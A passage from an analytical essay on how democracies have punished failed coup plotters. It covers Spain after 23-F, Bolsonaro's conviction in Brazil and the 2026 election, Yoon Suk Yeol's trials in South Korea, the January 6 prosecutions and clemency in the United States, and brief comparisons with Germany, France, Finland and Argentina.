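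After 1984 the joint chiefs no longer had any command of their own, which removed a possible legal cover for a coup. In the plan for 23-F that Muñoz Bolaños reconstructs, the joint chiefs would have announced that they were taking power because the cabinet was captive. The joint chiefs backed the king instead, but the plotters had been able to imagine a military authority that looked lawful standing in for the government.

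Navajas Zubeldia's *No más golpes de Estado* describes Serra's handling of officers as a carrot followed by a stick. In June 1984 the government raised military pay by 15.5% for sergeants, rising to 33.2% for lieutenant generals. It then set out to cut the forces' command staff from 66,505 to 58,223. Those who volunteered for a new "transitional reserve" kept their pay and could be promoted once more. The government didn't have to accuse anyone, so the cuts caused less resentment than a purge. But the scheme was a poor way to remove disloyal officers, because they could choose to stay.

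Serra therefore used appointments as well. He replaced the chiefs of staff in 1984, 1986 and 1989, and the ministry took over more of the decisions on promotion. According to press reports cited by Navajas Zubeldia, the ministry expelled 12 men convicted over 23-F and assigned two convicted majors to posts they had not requested. But a court ordered it to reinstate five officers who had signed a manifesto sympathetic to the plotters. Unlike de Gaulle, who could dismiss officers by decree in 1961, Serra had to defend his decisions before judges. One of his most effective measures was a short order limiting teachers at the military academies to six years in post. By his account, it replaced 70% of them within two years.

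Laws passed in 1985 also reformed military justice by confining military courts to strictly military matters and separating the work of judges from that of commanders. Previously, regional commanders had signed sentences, as General Quintana's dispute over Tejero's punishment in 1980 showed. From June 1986, ordinary courts would try rebellion in peacetime, so future plotters would face civilian judges from the start. Under the draft military code, a plotter who reported a rebellion would escape punishment, which would give each conspirator a reason to report it before the others did.

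The government was more cautious with officers who had supported democracy before the transition. Military courts had convicted some officers in the 1970s for belonging to the Democratic Military Union, a secret group, and they had to wait for amnesty until after the 1986 change of chiefs. By then González had pardoned one of the 23-F plotters.

### NATO and the European Community

Spain joined NATO in May 1982 and the European Community in January 1986. Either membership could explain the army's calm just as well as Serra's reforms. NATO gave officers foreign postings and an external enemy to prepare for, whereas Franco had trained them to look for enemies inside Spain. Ministers took NATO's main decisions on defence, which raised the standing of Spain's civilian defence minister. Oliart had considered membership essential for teaching the army democratic habits.

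NATO membership did not deter the technicians, who planned their coup five months after Spain joined. Their papers predicted tacit support from the United States and Britain. NATO had not prevented coups in Greece in 1967 or Turkey in 1980 either. The European Community was a stronger deterrent in principle because it admitted only democracies, and Spanish business would have lost its place in the common market under a junta. But the A Coruña plot collapsed before Spain signed the treaty of accession.

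Both memberships probably did more to keep the army quiet in the long run than to stop any particular plot. Jesús del Olmo, who worked for both Oliart and Serra, remembered fierce resistance to change that began to ease only in 1985 or 1986. By then Spain was entering the Community, Serra's laws were taking effect and the main plotters were in prison, so the timing cannot show which mattered most.

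### How the prisoners were released

All the surviving 23-F prisoners got out early. Ara gives these dates:

| Prisoner | Final sentence | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez Iglesias | 6 years | Pardon, 1984 |
| Manchado | 8 years | Parole, 1985 |
| San Martín | 10 years | Parole, 1986 |
| Pardo Zancada | 12 years | Parole, 1987 |
| Torres Rojas | 12 years | Released, 1988 |
| Armada | 30 years | Partial pardon, 1988 |
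| Milans del Bosch | 30 years | Released for ill health, 1991 |
| Tejero | 30 years | Parole, 1996 |

Milans's deputy chief of staff, Diego Ibáñez Inglés, died in 1987 while serving his sentence. Sources disagree on how long the leaders served, partly because they count from different dates. Ara says Tejero served 13 years, counting from the Supreme Court's judgment in 1983. Ara's *Everything we still don't know about February 23rd* says 15, which fits counting from his arrest in February 1981.

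Only Gómez Iglesias and Armada received pardons, and both had declared that they accepted the Constitution. Armada's pardon also cited his health. Milans never renounced the coup, and the cabinet refused Tejero a pardon in 1993, although it moved him to an open regime that let him spend time outside prison. A pardon was a political favour, so the government could ask for a political concession. Parole and release on health grounds depended mainly on time served, conduct or illness, so a prisoner could obtain them without changing his views.

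The declaration was easy to make and is weak evidence of what either man believed. It was not a confession, and Armada continued to deny planning the coup. But the plotters had claimed at their trial to be saving Spain from its new political order, and a general who formally accepted that order could no longer serve as a symbol of resistance to it. The Reichstag had required no such declaration when it amnestied Kapp's associates in 1925.

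The government also timed its pardons carefully. After pardoning Gómez Iglesias, it hinted in December 1984 that there would be no more, and it waited until 1988, three years after the last known plot, to pardon Armada.

### The files released in 2026

On 25 February 2026 the government published files on 23-F, and Tejero died the same day, aged 93. Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026) reports that six Cesid agents took part, according to an internal document from the service. Some knew of the plan beforehand, and others gave practical help or worked on the cover-up. The court martial had tried only two Cesid officers and acquitted one of them, Major Cortina, so at least four of the six never stood trial with the other plotters. The document shows that the service knew of more suspects than came before the judges, though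 an internal report would not be sufficient proof in court. The journalist Andreu Farràs adds that agents who had accused Cortina were later purged.

Ara's *Tejero, the 23-F and the ironies of fate* concludes that the young democracy did not want a thorough investigation, perhaps because it would have implicated too many powerful people. That is plausible, but the editorial's claim that everyone except Tejero and Milans was pardoned is overstated, since most of the others served part of their sentences and left on parole.

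Ara's *Six agents of the Spanish secret services were involved in the coup* describes a police plan to storm Congress that anticipated between 80 and 110 deaths. That estimate helps to explain the decision to grant Tejero's subordinates impunity in return for his surrender, which looks reasonable by comparison. Ara's *A group of coup plotters with ties to Tejero planned to kill* quotes a document reporting that plotters regretted having left the king free. The 1982 plan to aim artillery at his palace suggests that other plotters also considered this a mistake.

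### What stopped the plots

The long sentences given to Milans and Tejero did not deter the technicians, who were planning their coup within months of the verdict. They could still hope that a successful coup would free the two men, and most of the other defendants had received much lighter terms. The Supreme Court's judgment of April 1983 made punishment look more certain, but the technicians' leaders were already in custody.

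Arrest and removal from command had a clearer effect. Muñoz Bolaños identifies several separate networks of plotters before 23-F. The networks led by Armada, Tejero and San Martín collapsed once their leaders were in custody. The one network that the arrests had missed, the technicians, produced the next serious plot. After the authorities caught its leaders, only isolated officers remained. This is close to a natural experiment, though the technicians may also have been more determined or secretive than the rest.

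Nobody rebuilt the networks because their leaders were discredited. They had blamed one another in court and refused to take responsibility, which Muñoz Bolaños thinks did them great harm within the army. Armada's military supporters abandoned conspiracy, although Muñoz Bolaños notes that the government's more conservative policies after the coup also gave them less reason to rebel. Later plotters seem to have been increasingly isolated, judging by their methods. Milans had put tanks on the streets in 1981, the technicians could not count on a complete unit in 1982, and Ynestrillas resorted to planning a bomb attack in 1985.

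Removing officers from command therefore probably did the most to stop the plots in the first years, with discredit making the result last. The length of the sentences mattered less, though it kept the three leaders, Armada, Milans and Tejero, in custody while the army changed. They had no troops when they were released, and no known plot formed around any of them.

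## Brazil, South Korea and the United States: when the accused is a president

Tejero stood for parliament from prison in October 1982, and his party won about 0.14% of the vote. In October 2026 Senator Flávio Bolsonaro ran for president of Brazil, promising to pardon his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was serving 27 years for plotting a coup. Flávio won more than 48% of the runoff vote, as Osborn reported in *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026).

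Dismissal took away most of the Spanish officers' power, but a former president keeps his party, his voters and the allies whose careers depend on his return. The nearest equivalent to dismissing him is disqualification, a ban on standing for office. A relative or ally can still run in his place and, after winning, undo the punishment.

Prosecutors also have difficulty applying laws against rebellion to a president who attempts a self-coup, because those laws usually describe an attack on the government and he is the head of it. Lawyers in Brazil and the United States had to ask whether such laws covered a president.

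### Brazil's amnesty of 1979

Brazil's armed forces seized power in 1964 and ruled until 1985. In August 1979 the last military president, João Figueiredo, signed an amnesty for political crimes and crimes "connected" with them. Exiles came home and most political prisoners went free. Courts interpreted "connected" crimes to include torture and murder by state agents, so the amnesty also protected the regime. The Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in 2010 by seven votes to two, treating the law as a bargain that had made the return to democracy possible. A truth commission later counted 434 people dead or missing, but almost no prosecutions of those responsible have succeeded.

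Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, built part of his political career on praising that regime. When he voted as a deputy to impeach President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, he dedicated his vote to a colonel who had run a notorious torture centre. Many Brazilians blame the amnesty for what he did in 2022. It may have affected how much risk the officers around him thought they were taking, but it doesn't explain the timing. The torturers stayed free throughout the 37 years after 1985, and no military plot came close to removing a government in that period.

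### The plot and the judgment of September 2025

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. He then talked to the commanders of the armed forces about a decree to overturn the result. The army and air force commanders refused to support it. The air force commander testified that Admiral Almir Garnier, the head of the navy, had offered Bolsonaro his men. Garnier denied this. General Mario Fernandes, a presidential aide, wrote a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court. Fernandes said he had only been putting his thoughts into a file. Colonel Muñoz Gutiérrez had made a similar claim in Spain, saying he drew up his plans for fun.

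On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office and while Bolsonaro was in Florida, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many of them called on the army to intervene.

A five-member panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro on 11 September 2025 by four votes to one. It found him guilty of attempting a coup, attempting to abolish democratic rule by violence, leading an armed criminal organisation and two offences of damaging property. The panel also convicted the seven men tried with him.

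| Defendant | Position under Bolsonaro | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jair Bolsonaro | President | 27 years 3 months |
| General Walter Braga Netto | Defence minister, then running mate | 26 years |
| Admiral Almir Garnier | Commander of the navy | 24 years |
| Anderson Torres | Justice minister | 24 years |
| General Augusto Heleno | Chief security adviser | 21 years |
| General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira | Defence minister | 19 years |
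| Alexandre Ramagem | Head of the intelligence agency | 16 years 1 month |
| Lieutenant Colonel Mauro Cid | Personal aide | 2 years |

Cid's sentence was short because he had testified against the others. The defence pointed out that he had changed his story several times, but the judges also had messages, documents and testimony from the two commanders who refused. By the end of 2025 the panel had convicted 29 of the 31 people it tried as organisers, including officers from the army's special forces. Brazil had never sent generals to prison for attempting a coup.

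### The dissent

Justice Luiz Fux spent most of a day reading out his reasons for voting to acquit Bolsonaro. He thought the case belonged in a lower court because Bolsonaro no longer held office, and that if the Supreme Court did hear it, all 11 justices should have sat. The court had changed its own rule in March 2025 to keep such cases after a politician leaves office, only two weeks before it accepted the charges against Bolsonaro. Fux also said the defence had too little time to examine a huge amount of digital evidence.

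Fux held that discussing a decree was preparation, which Brazilian law does not punish, and that a sitting president cannot overthrow his own government. The majority replied that putting a decree before the commanders was already an attempt. The law, which Bolsonaro himself signed in 2021, also covers self-coups better than Fux allowed. One clause punishes attempts to depose the government, and another punishes violent attempts to stop the constitutional powers, including Congress and the courts, from functioning.

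Fux's votes were also uneven. He voted to convict Braga Netto and Cid of trying to abolish democratic rule but to acquit Bolsonaro, the president they had served. He had earlier voted to convict many of the rioters in the same court.

Bolsonaro's procedural objections are harder to dismiss. Because the Supreme Court tried him first, he had no higher court to appeal to, and under its rules he would have needed a second vote for acquittal to obtain a fuller review. Moraes sat as a judge in the case after supervising the investigation, even though he was one of the plotters' intended victims. The other justices could have heard the case without him, although a rule disqualifying any threatened judge would let defendants remove judges by threatening them. De Gaulle's critics had made similar complaints about the High Military Tribunal, and they had stronger grounds because he created that court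 after the putsch.

### The ban on standing for office

Brazil disqualified Bolsonaro long before it convicted him. In June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar him from office until 2030 because he had summoned foreign ambassadors before the 2022 election and told them, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were unsafe. The judges did not have to decide whether there had been a coup attempt, so they could act within six months of his leaving office. His criminal conviction later extended the ban until eight years after his sentence ends.

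The ban kept Jair Bolsonaro from running in 2026. But in December 2025 he chose his son Flávio as his candidate, and the party backed his choice. Flávio called the trial a great farce and promised his father an amnesty, according to RTP's *Flávio Bolsonaro promete conceder amnistia ao pai* (2026).

Lula's career helps explain why many voters distrust such bans. A corruption conviction kept him out of the 2018 election, which Bolsonaro won, and the Supreme Court later overturned his convictions on procedural grounds. Bolsonaro's supporters could reasonably expect that judges might one day reverse their rulings against him too.

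### Brazil after the 2026 election

Congress tried to shorten the sentences before the voters had their say. In December 2025 it passed a bill that stops judges from adding together the penalties for the two main crimes against democracy and lets prisoners leave closed prison sooner. Lula vetoed it on the third anniversary of the riot, but Congress overrode him. By November 2026 the law was before the Supreme Court, as was a request to review Bolsonaro's conviction, according to Verenicz (2026), in *Após derrota de Flávio, quais caminhos podem tirar Bolsonaro da prisão?*

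Flávio led the first round on 4 October, but Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.75% of the vote, according to The Irish Times' *Lula wins fourth term as Brazil's president over Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). If fewer than one voter in fifty had switched sides, Brazil would have elected Flávio, who had pledged to free Jair Bolsonaro, the chief plotter. Jair remains under house arrest and barred from running for office, and a pardon is very unlikely while Lula is president. Even a pardon from Flávio would not have restored his right to run, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Se eleito, Flávio Bolsonaro poderia perdoar Jair* (2026).

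The congressional results were much better for him. His Liberal Party won 19 of the 54 Senate seats at stake, and most of the new Congress favours an amnesty, according to CR Hoy's *Brasil eligió un Congreso que podría conceder amnistía a Jair Bolsonaro* (2026). Lula could veto an amnesty, but an absolute majority of each house could override him. The Supreme Court would then have to rule on it. *Vitória de Lula enterra planos de indulto para Bolsonaro* (Borges, 2026) describes the view that crimes of this kind cannot be amnestied. In 2023 the court annulled a pardon that Bolsonaro, as president, had given to a deputy convicted of threatening its justices.

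His allies therefore also plan to impeach some of the justices, according to La Nación's *El bolsonarismo gana fuerza en el Congreso de Brasil* (2026), which would need the votes of 54 of the 81 senators. Verenicz reports that Davi Alcolumbre, the Senate's president, has been seeking a deal on a pardon or amnesty.

Flávio called the result "inexplicable" and made a legal request for its annulment. The punishment of his father's generals may not explain the difference from 2022, because Jair Bolsonaro was still president then and could summon the commanders to his residence, while Flávio had no authority over any soldier. Whether the punishment deters coups will be properly tested only when a president who has lost an election asks the armed forces for help again.

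### South Korea's first trials of former presidents

General Chun Doo-hwan took control of South Korea's army in December 1979 and extended martial law to the whole country the following May. By the official count, his troops killed around 200 people when they crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju. He then became president, and his fellow plotter Roh Tae-woo succeeded him in 1988 after winning a free election.

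In 1995 South Korean prosecutors declined to charge former presidents Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, arguing that nobody could be punished for a coup that had succeeded. After public protests, parliament passed a special law that removed the time limit on prosecution. Five of the nine Constitutional Court judges thought the law was invalid if the limit had already expired, but striking it down required six votes. In August 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years in prison. An appeals court reduced the sentences to life and 17 years.

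President Kim Young-sam pardoned Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo in December 1997, after they had spent about two years in custody. President-elect Kim Dae-jung agreed to the pardons, although a military court under Chun had sentenced him to death. Chun and Roh did not have to admit guilt to be pardoned. Chun denied responsibility for the killings in Gwangju in a memoir published 20 years later, and he died in 2021 without apologising.

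No general attempted a coup after the trials, but they were not the only reason. In 1993, three years before the trials, Kim Young-sam purged the army of Hanahoe, the secret officers' club through which Chun had organised his seizure of power. This removed the officers most likely to attempt another coup.

The pardons also set a pattern that continued when courts convicted two more former presidents of corruption and later presidents pardoned both. Yoon Suk Yeol, a career prosecutor who became president in 2022, signed one of those pardons. He knew well that a Korean president could be convicted and that a pardon usually cut the sentence short.

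### Yoon's martial law

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition majority in the National Assembly of paralysing the state. Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly, but 190 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, which also barred him from public office for five years.

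In January 2025, hours after a judge approved Yoon Suk Yeol's detention, his supporters stormed the courthouse in western Seoul and smashed windows and equipment. The violence did not grow into an armed campaign, and his party lost the presidential election that June.

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time", according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Yoon appealed, and maintains that he used a constitutional power to alert the public and never meant to set up authoritarian rule. The short duration of martial law fits his account but proves little, because the Assembly ended it against his wishes. His account also doesn't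 easily explain why teams were sent to arrest politicians.

The prosecutors also appealed and are seeking the death penalty. A convicted ringleader can receive only death or life imprisonment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Because South Korea has executed nobody since 1997, the choice would matter mainly for parole, which is open to prisoners serving life but not to those sentenced to death. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026), and either side can then appeal to the Supreme Court.

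Parliament had also intervened in these trials, ordering the Seoul courts in December 2025 to set up dedicated panels for insurrection cases. Early drafts of the law gave outsiders a role in choosing the judges, but after objections that this was unconstitutional, the final version left the choice to the courts. South Korea thus avoided the hand-picking of judges that damaged de Gaulle's tribunals.

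### The commanders and the question of intent

On 21 September 2026 the district court sentenced five former commanders (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

| Commander | Post in December 2024 | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defence counterintelligence | 30 years | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Defence of the capital | 30 years | 15 years |
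| Moon Sang-ho | Defence intelligence | 20 years | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 25 years | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Special forces | 20 years | 9 years |

The court said the officers had abandoned the military's political neutrality by sending troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organising the arrest teams. Yeo received the longest term because he had tried to have politicians arrested and had known from earlier meetings that the purpose was illegal. Park nominally commanded the whole operation but received eight years less than Yeo, so rank alone did not determine the sentences. Kwak had testified publicly that Yoon told him to drag members out of the chamber.

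Other courts have set limits on these prosecutions. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that in October judges acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant. The most important ruling concerned Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, whose sentence an appeals court had cut from 23 years to 15. The New Indian Express' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ordered a retrial on 19 November. The court called martial law unconstitutional but held that prosecutors must strictly prove that each participant intended to subvert the constitutional order. It ruled that Han's proposal to convene ministers before the declaration did not prove this intent, but upheld his conviction for what he did afterwards, including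 discussing plans to blockade parliament.

This standard protects officials who were drawn in, but it also gives careful accomplices a reason not to ask questions. It may help the commanders more than Yoon, because the trial court found that he set the aims himself.

Courts have both convicted and acquitted Yoon in his other cases. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reported that the court upheld a seven-year term in July, in the first of his martial law cases to reach it. In November it confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge. On 4 December 2026 the High Court reduced a separate 30-year sentence to 23 years. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. The judges called this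 "highly reprehensible" but narrowed the crime of benefiting the enemy to acts that actually harm South Korea's military interests.

Yoon's life sentence is not final, and the current president, Lee Jae Myung, was one of the politicians Yoon's men had orders to arrest. So the decision whether to pardon Yoon will probably fall to a later president, and it will show whether South Korea has stopped pardoning convicted former presidents.

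### The United States: 6 January 2021

Donald Trump lost the US presidential election of November 2020 and claimed that fraud had caused his defeat, but produced no evidence that persuaded any court. His allies assembled rival slates of electors in seven states he had lost, and he pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject the real electors' votes or delay counting them. On 6 January 2021, after Trump spoke at a nearby rally, a crowd broke into the Capitol and interrupted the count for several hours. Rioters injured about 140 police officers. Congress finished the count that night, and Trump left office on 20 January.

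Scholars disagree about whether the events of January 6, 2021 were a coup attempt. They don't meet Powell and Thyne's definition, since the crowd was not trying to remove the sitting executive. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call them an attempted self-coup because Trump tried to keep power by coercing another branch of government. The Cline Center also classified them as a coup attempt. In a 2022 civil case, a federal judge described the plan to use Pence to overturn the election as "a coup in search of a legal theory", but he was ruling on whether lawyers had to hand over emails, not on whether anyone was guilty.

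Those who reject the word "coup" point out that Trump gave no orders to troops and told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically". They argue that losing candidates are entitled to use lawsuits and political pressure as he did, and they see a protest that became a riot. Whether the word fits depends largely on two questions that no criminal court has decided: whether the pressure on officials and the attack on the Capitol were parts of one effort, and whether Trump believed what he said about fraud.

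### The prosecutions

By January 2025 the Justice Department had charged nearly 1,600 people, and more than 1,200 had been convicted. About 600 were charged with assaulting or obstructing police. Juries convicted leaders of two far-right groups, the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, of seditious conspiracy, which means agreeing to oppose the government's authority by force. Enrique Tarrio of the Proud Boys received 22 years, although he was not in Washington that day, and Stewart Rhodes of the Oath Keepers received 18.

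Trump's supporters called the prosecutions excessive. They objected to long detention before trial, to juries drawn from a heavily Democratic city, and to the prosecution of people who had walked through the building without hurting anyone. The Supreme Court partly supported them in June 2024, ruling that prosecutors had applied an obstruction law too broadly in charging hundreds of the defendants. But judges appointed by presidents of both parties imposed the sentences, which were often lighter than prosecutors had requested. About 40% of the 1,100 people sentenced by then received no prison term. The complaint is strongest for non-violent defendants charged with the obstruction felony and weakest for those who beat police officers or planned to use force.

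Special counsel Jack Smith charged Trump in August 2023 with conspiring to defraud the United States, obstructing Congress and violating the right to have votes counted. He did not charge insurrection. In his final report, he explained that he had found no earlier case in which prosecutors used that charge against someone inside the government trying to keep power. Fux saw the same gap in Brazil's law, and Smith dealt with it by choosing other offences.

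The case never reached a jury. In July 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have wide immunity for official acts, so the trial judge had to decide which acts were official. Trump won the election that November, and Smith dropped the case because Justice Department policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president. Smith wrote that the evidence would have been enough to convict, while Trump called the case political persecution. A state prosecution in Georgia ended in November 2025.

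The United States also failed to disqualify Trump. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him in his second impeachment, ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed before it could ban him from office. Colorado's highest court later removed him from the state's ballot under a constitutional clause written after the Civil War to keep insurrectionists out of office. In March 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, ruling that states cannot enforce the clause against presidential candidates. Brazil's electoral judges, by contrast, barred Bolsonaro more than three years before the next presidential election. Whether or not their reasoning was sound, the early ban meant Brazil avoided a campaign in which the leading candidate was running to end his own prosecution.

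### The clemency of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump pardoned almost everyone convicted over the attack and shortened the sentences of 14 others, including Rhodes, to time served. He also told the Justice Department to drop about 300 pending cases. The pardons covered people who had assaulted police as well as those who had only trespassed. Trump said the pardons ended a grave national injustice.

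De Gaulle released the OAS's followers over several years and its leaders last, once the organisation was defunct. Trump freed leaders and followers on the same day, and they had acted on his behalf, whereas the OAS had been de Gaulle's enemy. Earlier governments in Germany, France and Spain had granted clemency to secure calm or win votes, but none of them owed its position to the man the plotters had tried to keep in power.

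The Justice Department also fired more than a dozen lawyers who had worked on Smith's cases. Future prosecutors therefore have to consider what will happen to their careers if the defendant wins an election, a risk that Ebermayer and Conde did not face in this form.

Some pardoned people have faced new charges. In October 2025, police arrested a pardoned rioter for threatening to kill Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. A few such cases among about 1,500 people do not show that clemency encourages political violence, since some would have offended anyway. The earlier convictions may have deterred people, because the crowds that gathered when Trump appeared in court in 2023 were much smaller than the police had prepared for. But he was also out of office and had not called a mass rally like the one in 2021.

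Because of the clemency, the next group of supporters may expect that they will not serve their sentences if their side wins the following election, and that lasting punishment therefore depends on votes as well as on courts. No presidential election has taken place since the clemency. In 2022 Congress also rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes, stating that the vice president has no power to reject them and making objections much harder to raise. If the next count passes without disruption, those rules may explain it as well as the courts' actions do.

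## What the cases show when set side by side

The trials of Jair Bolsonaro, Yoon Suk Yeol and the Capitol rioters are too recent for anyone to judge their long-term effects, but enough time has passed since the German, French and Spanish coup attempts to see what happened to those democracies.

| | Germany 1920 | France 1961 | Spain 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Ordinary supreme court | Special courts with judges chosen by the government | Highest military court, then the civilian Supreme Court |
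| Participants tried | 3, against about 705 cases opened | About 114 officers | 33; most of the 200 guards who took Congress faced no charge |
| Heaviest sentence | 5 years of fortress detention | Death, but no executions for the putsch itself; 15 years for the leaders caught at once | 30 years |
| Time served by leaders | None after a verdict | 5 to 6 years | About 8, 10 and 15 years |
| Removal from command | 54 of the 775 officers examined | About 220 officers; three parachute regiments dissolved | At least 12 officers expelled; slower change through retirement and promotion |
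| Later attempts | Murders of politicians in 1921–22; Munich putsch in 1923 | No coup; OAS terrorism, and plots to kill de Gaulle until 1964 | Plans uncovered in 1982 and 1985; no overt attempt |
| Democracy | Ended in 1933 | Survived | Survived |

The figures in the participants row measure different things. The German figure is a share of the cases the authorities opened, the French one counts only officers, and the Spanish one leaves out the soldiers who drove tanks through Valencia. Still, each country tried only a small share of the participants.

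### Severity and certainty

The table seems to support harsh punishment more clearly when cases are compared by sentence than by time served. Democracy fared better where sentences were longer, but Challe, Zeller, Jouhaud and Salan spent between five and just over six years in prison, about the length of the sentences that German courts gave Jagow in 1921 and Hitler in 1924. The main difference is that the French generals actually served that time. Spain later held Tejero more than twice as long as France held any of its generals, but neither country has had another overt coup attempt, so the table gives no evidence that the extra years made Spain safer.

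The timing of later plots is also evidence against the idea that severe sentences prevent coups. Germany had no major putsch after 1923, although its courts stayed as mild as before. In Spain, a new group of officers was planning a coup within months of the first 30-year sentences.

Certainty of punishment also rises from Germany to France to Spain. No court ruled on what Kapp, Lüttwitz or Ehrhardt had done in March 1920. In France, two of the four generals were in court within six weeks and the other two within 13 months. Spain had all three leaders in custody within days. The countries rank in the same order on certainty and severity, so we can't use these three cases to separate the effects of the two.

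The people who caused trouble after these coups failed were often plotters who had not been caught or charged. In Germany they included Ehrhardt, who was hiding in Bavaria, and Ludendorff, who was never charged. In France they were Salan, Jouhaud and other fugitives, and in Spain they were officers whom the investigators of 23-F had missed. This is partly to be expected, since prisoners cannot easily lead anything, and the most committed plotters may also be the best at escaping. Catching every general would not have prevented the OAS either, because it existed before the putsch. But a government probably gains more from catching the plotters still at large than from adding ten years to the sentences of those it already holds.

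### Breadth, judges and the timing of mercy

Germany and Spain both let most of the followers go, but only Spain's democracy survived, so wide prosecution does not seem to decide the outcome. Unlike Spain, Germany also let the leaders go.

Removal from command varied more. France dismissed hundreds of officers and dissolved their units, while Germany removed only 7% of the officers it examined. Spain expelled few men, yet its army stopped plotting within about five years, so a large purge isn't necessary either. Dismissal does have the practical advantage of being faster than a trial. In Brazil, De Bruin and Sullivan report that Lula replaced more than 100 Bolsonaro-appointed officers within months of taking office. No general heard a verdict until more than two years later.

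The type of court predicts very little about how harshly plotters were punished. An ordinary court was lenient in Leipzig in 1921, and a special court was lenient in Munich in 1924. A regular military court acquitted every defendant still present at the barricades trial in Paris, and a special one condemned Jouhaud to death a year later. In each case the judges' sympathies explain the result better than the type of court does. In Spain, Armada would have kept his six-year sentence if the prosecutor had not been able to appeal to different judges. The Munich court's verdict on Hitler was final. The tribunal's verdict on Salan was also final, so de Gaulle had no lawful way to challenge it.

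The timing of clemency fits the outcomes better, though the number of years that pass matters less than whether the plotters still have an organisation to return to. The Reichstag amnestied Kapp's followers less than five months after the putsch, and Bavaria released Hitler 13 months after his, when both movements still had men and weapons. France kept its generals in prison until the OAS had collapsed, and Spain pardoned Armada three years after the last known plot. South Korea is a partial exception. It freed Chun and Roh after only two years and had no further military coup, but President Kim Young-sam had already broken up the officers' club that had brought them to power.

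### Finland: mild sentences and a democracy that survived

Finland treated its failed coup plotters leniently in the 1930s and remained a democracy, so leniency by itself does not necessarily destroy one. The Lapua Movement, a nationalist organisation, had pushed parliament into banning communist activity in 1930, and its members had kidnapped political opponents, including a former president. On 27 February 1932 several hundred armed men broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, by firing at the building. Many belonged to the Civil Guard, a volunteer militia of about 100,000 men. The movement's leaders, including Kurt Martti Wallenius, a former chief of the general staff, joined them and demanded a new government.

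The movement had helped elect President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative. On 2 March he told the rebels by radio to go home and promised to punish only the leaders. The army stayed loyal and blocked the roads. Most of the Civil Guard did not join, and the revolt ended within days without a battle.

The courts gave the leaders short prison terms and suspended many of the other sentences. Wallenius even received another command in 1939, in the Winter War against the Soviet Union. But the government banned the Lapua Movement within weeks, using a law the movement had demanded against the communists. Its supporters founded a party, the Patriotic People's Movement, which won 14 of the 200 seats in parliament in both 1933 and 1936. Nobody attempted another coup, and in 1937 the Social Democrats entered the government.

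Svinhufvud's offer, like the German amnesty of August 1920, spared the followers and excluded the leaders. But Finland arrested the leaders at once, tried them and dissolved their organisation, while German officials let the leaders escape and judges then ruled that hardly anyone had been a leader. Finland is therefore evidence that sentences need not be long, though it is consistent with the view that punishment must be reliable.

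Finland's democracy may have survived for reasons other than reliable punishment. The kidnappings had already cost the Lapua Movement much of its public support, and the ban on communism had removed its main grievance. Svinhufvud could also speak to the rebels as a man of the right, which Ebert could not.

### Argentina: four mutinies and two kinds of response

Within four years, Argentina both made concessions to its army and used force against it. After the military dictatorship ended in 1983, President Raúl Alfonsín had the former rulers prosecuted, and in 1985 a civilian court sentenced two of them to life in prison. Prosecutors then turned to hundreds of serving officers accused of torture and murder.

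In April 1987 Major Ernesto Barreiro refused to appear before a judge. Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico supported him by seizing the infantry school at Campo de Mayo, outside Buenos Aires, and demanded an end to the trials. The units that Alfonsín ordered against Rico never arrived. On Easter Sunday Alfonsín went to the base and persuaded him to surrender. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which presumed that officers below the senior ranks had acted under orders and so ended most of the cases.

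Alfonsín denied making a bargain, and before the mutiny he had announced that he would distinguish between those who gave orders and those who obeyed. His account may be true, but officers could still conclude that the mutiny had worked. Rico rebelled again in January 1988, and this time loyal troops forced him to surrender. That December Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín led a third mutiny, which ended in negotiations. Soon afterward soldiers received higher pay and the army got a new chief.

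Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the mutineers in October 1989, along with many officers facing trial for abuses under the dictatorship. On 3 December 1990 Seineldín's followers rebelled again and seized the army's headquarters in Buenos Aires. Menem refused to negotiate, and the army stormed the buildings the same day. More than a dozen people died. Seineldín received a life sentence, and Argentina has had no military rebellion since.

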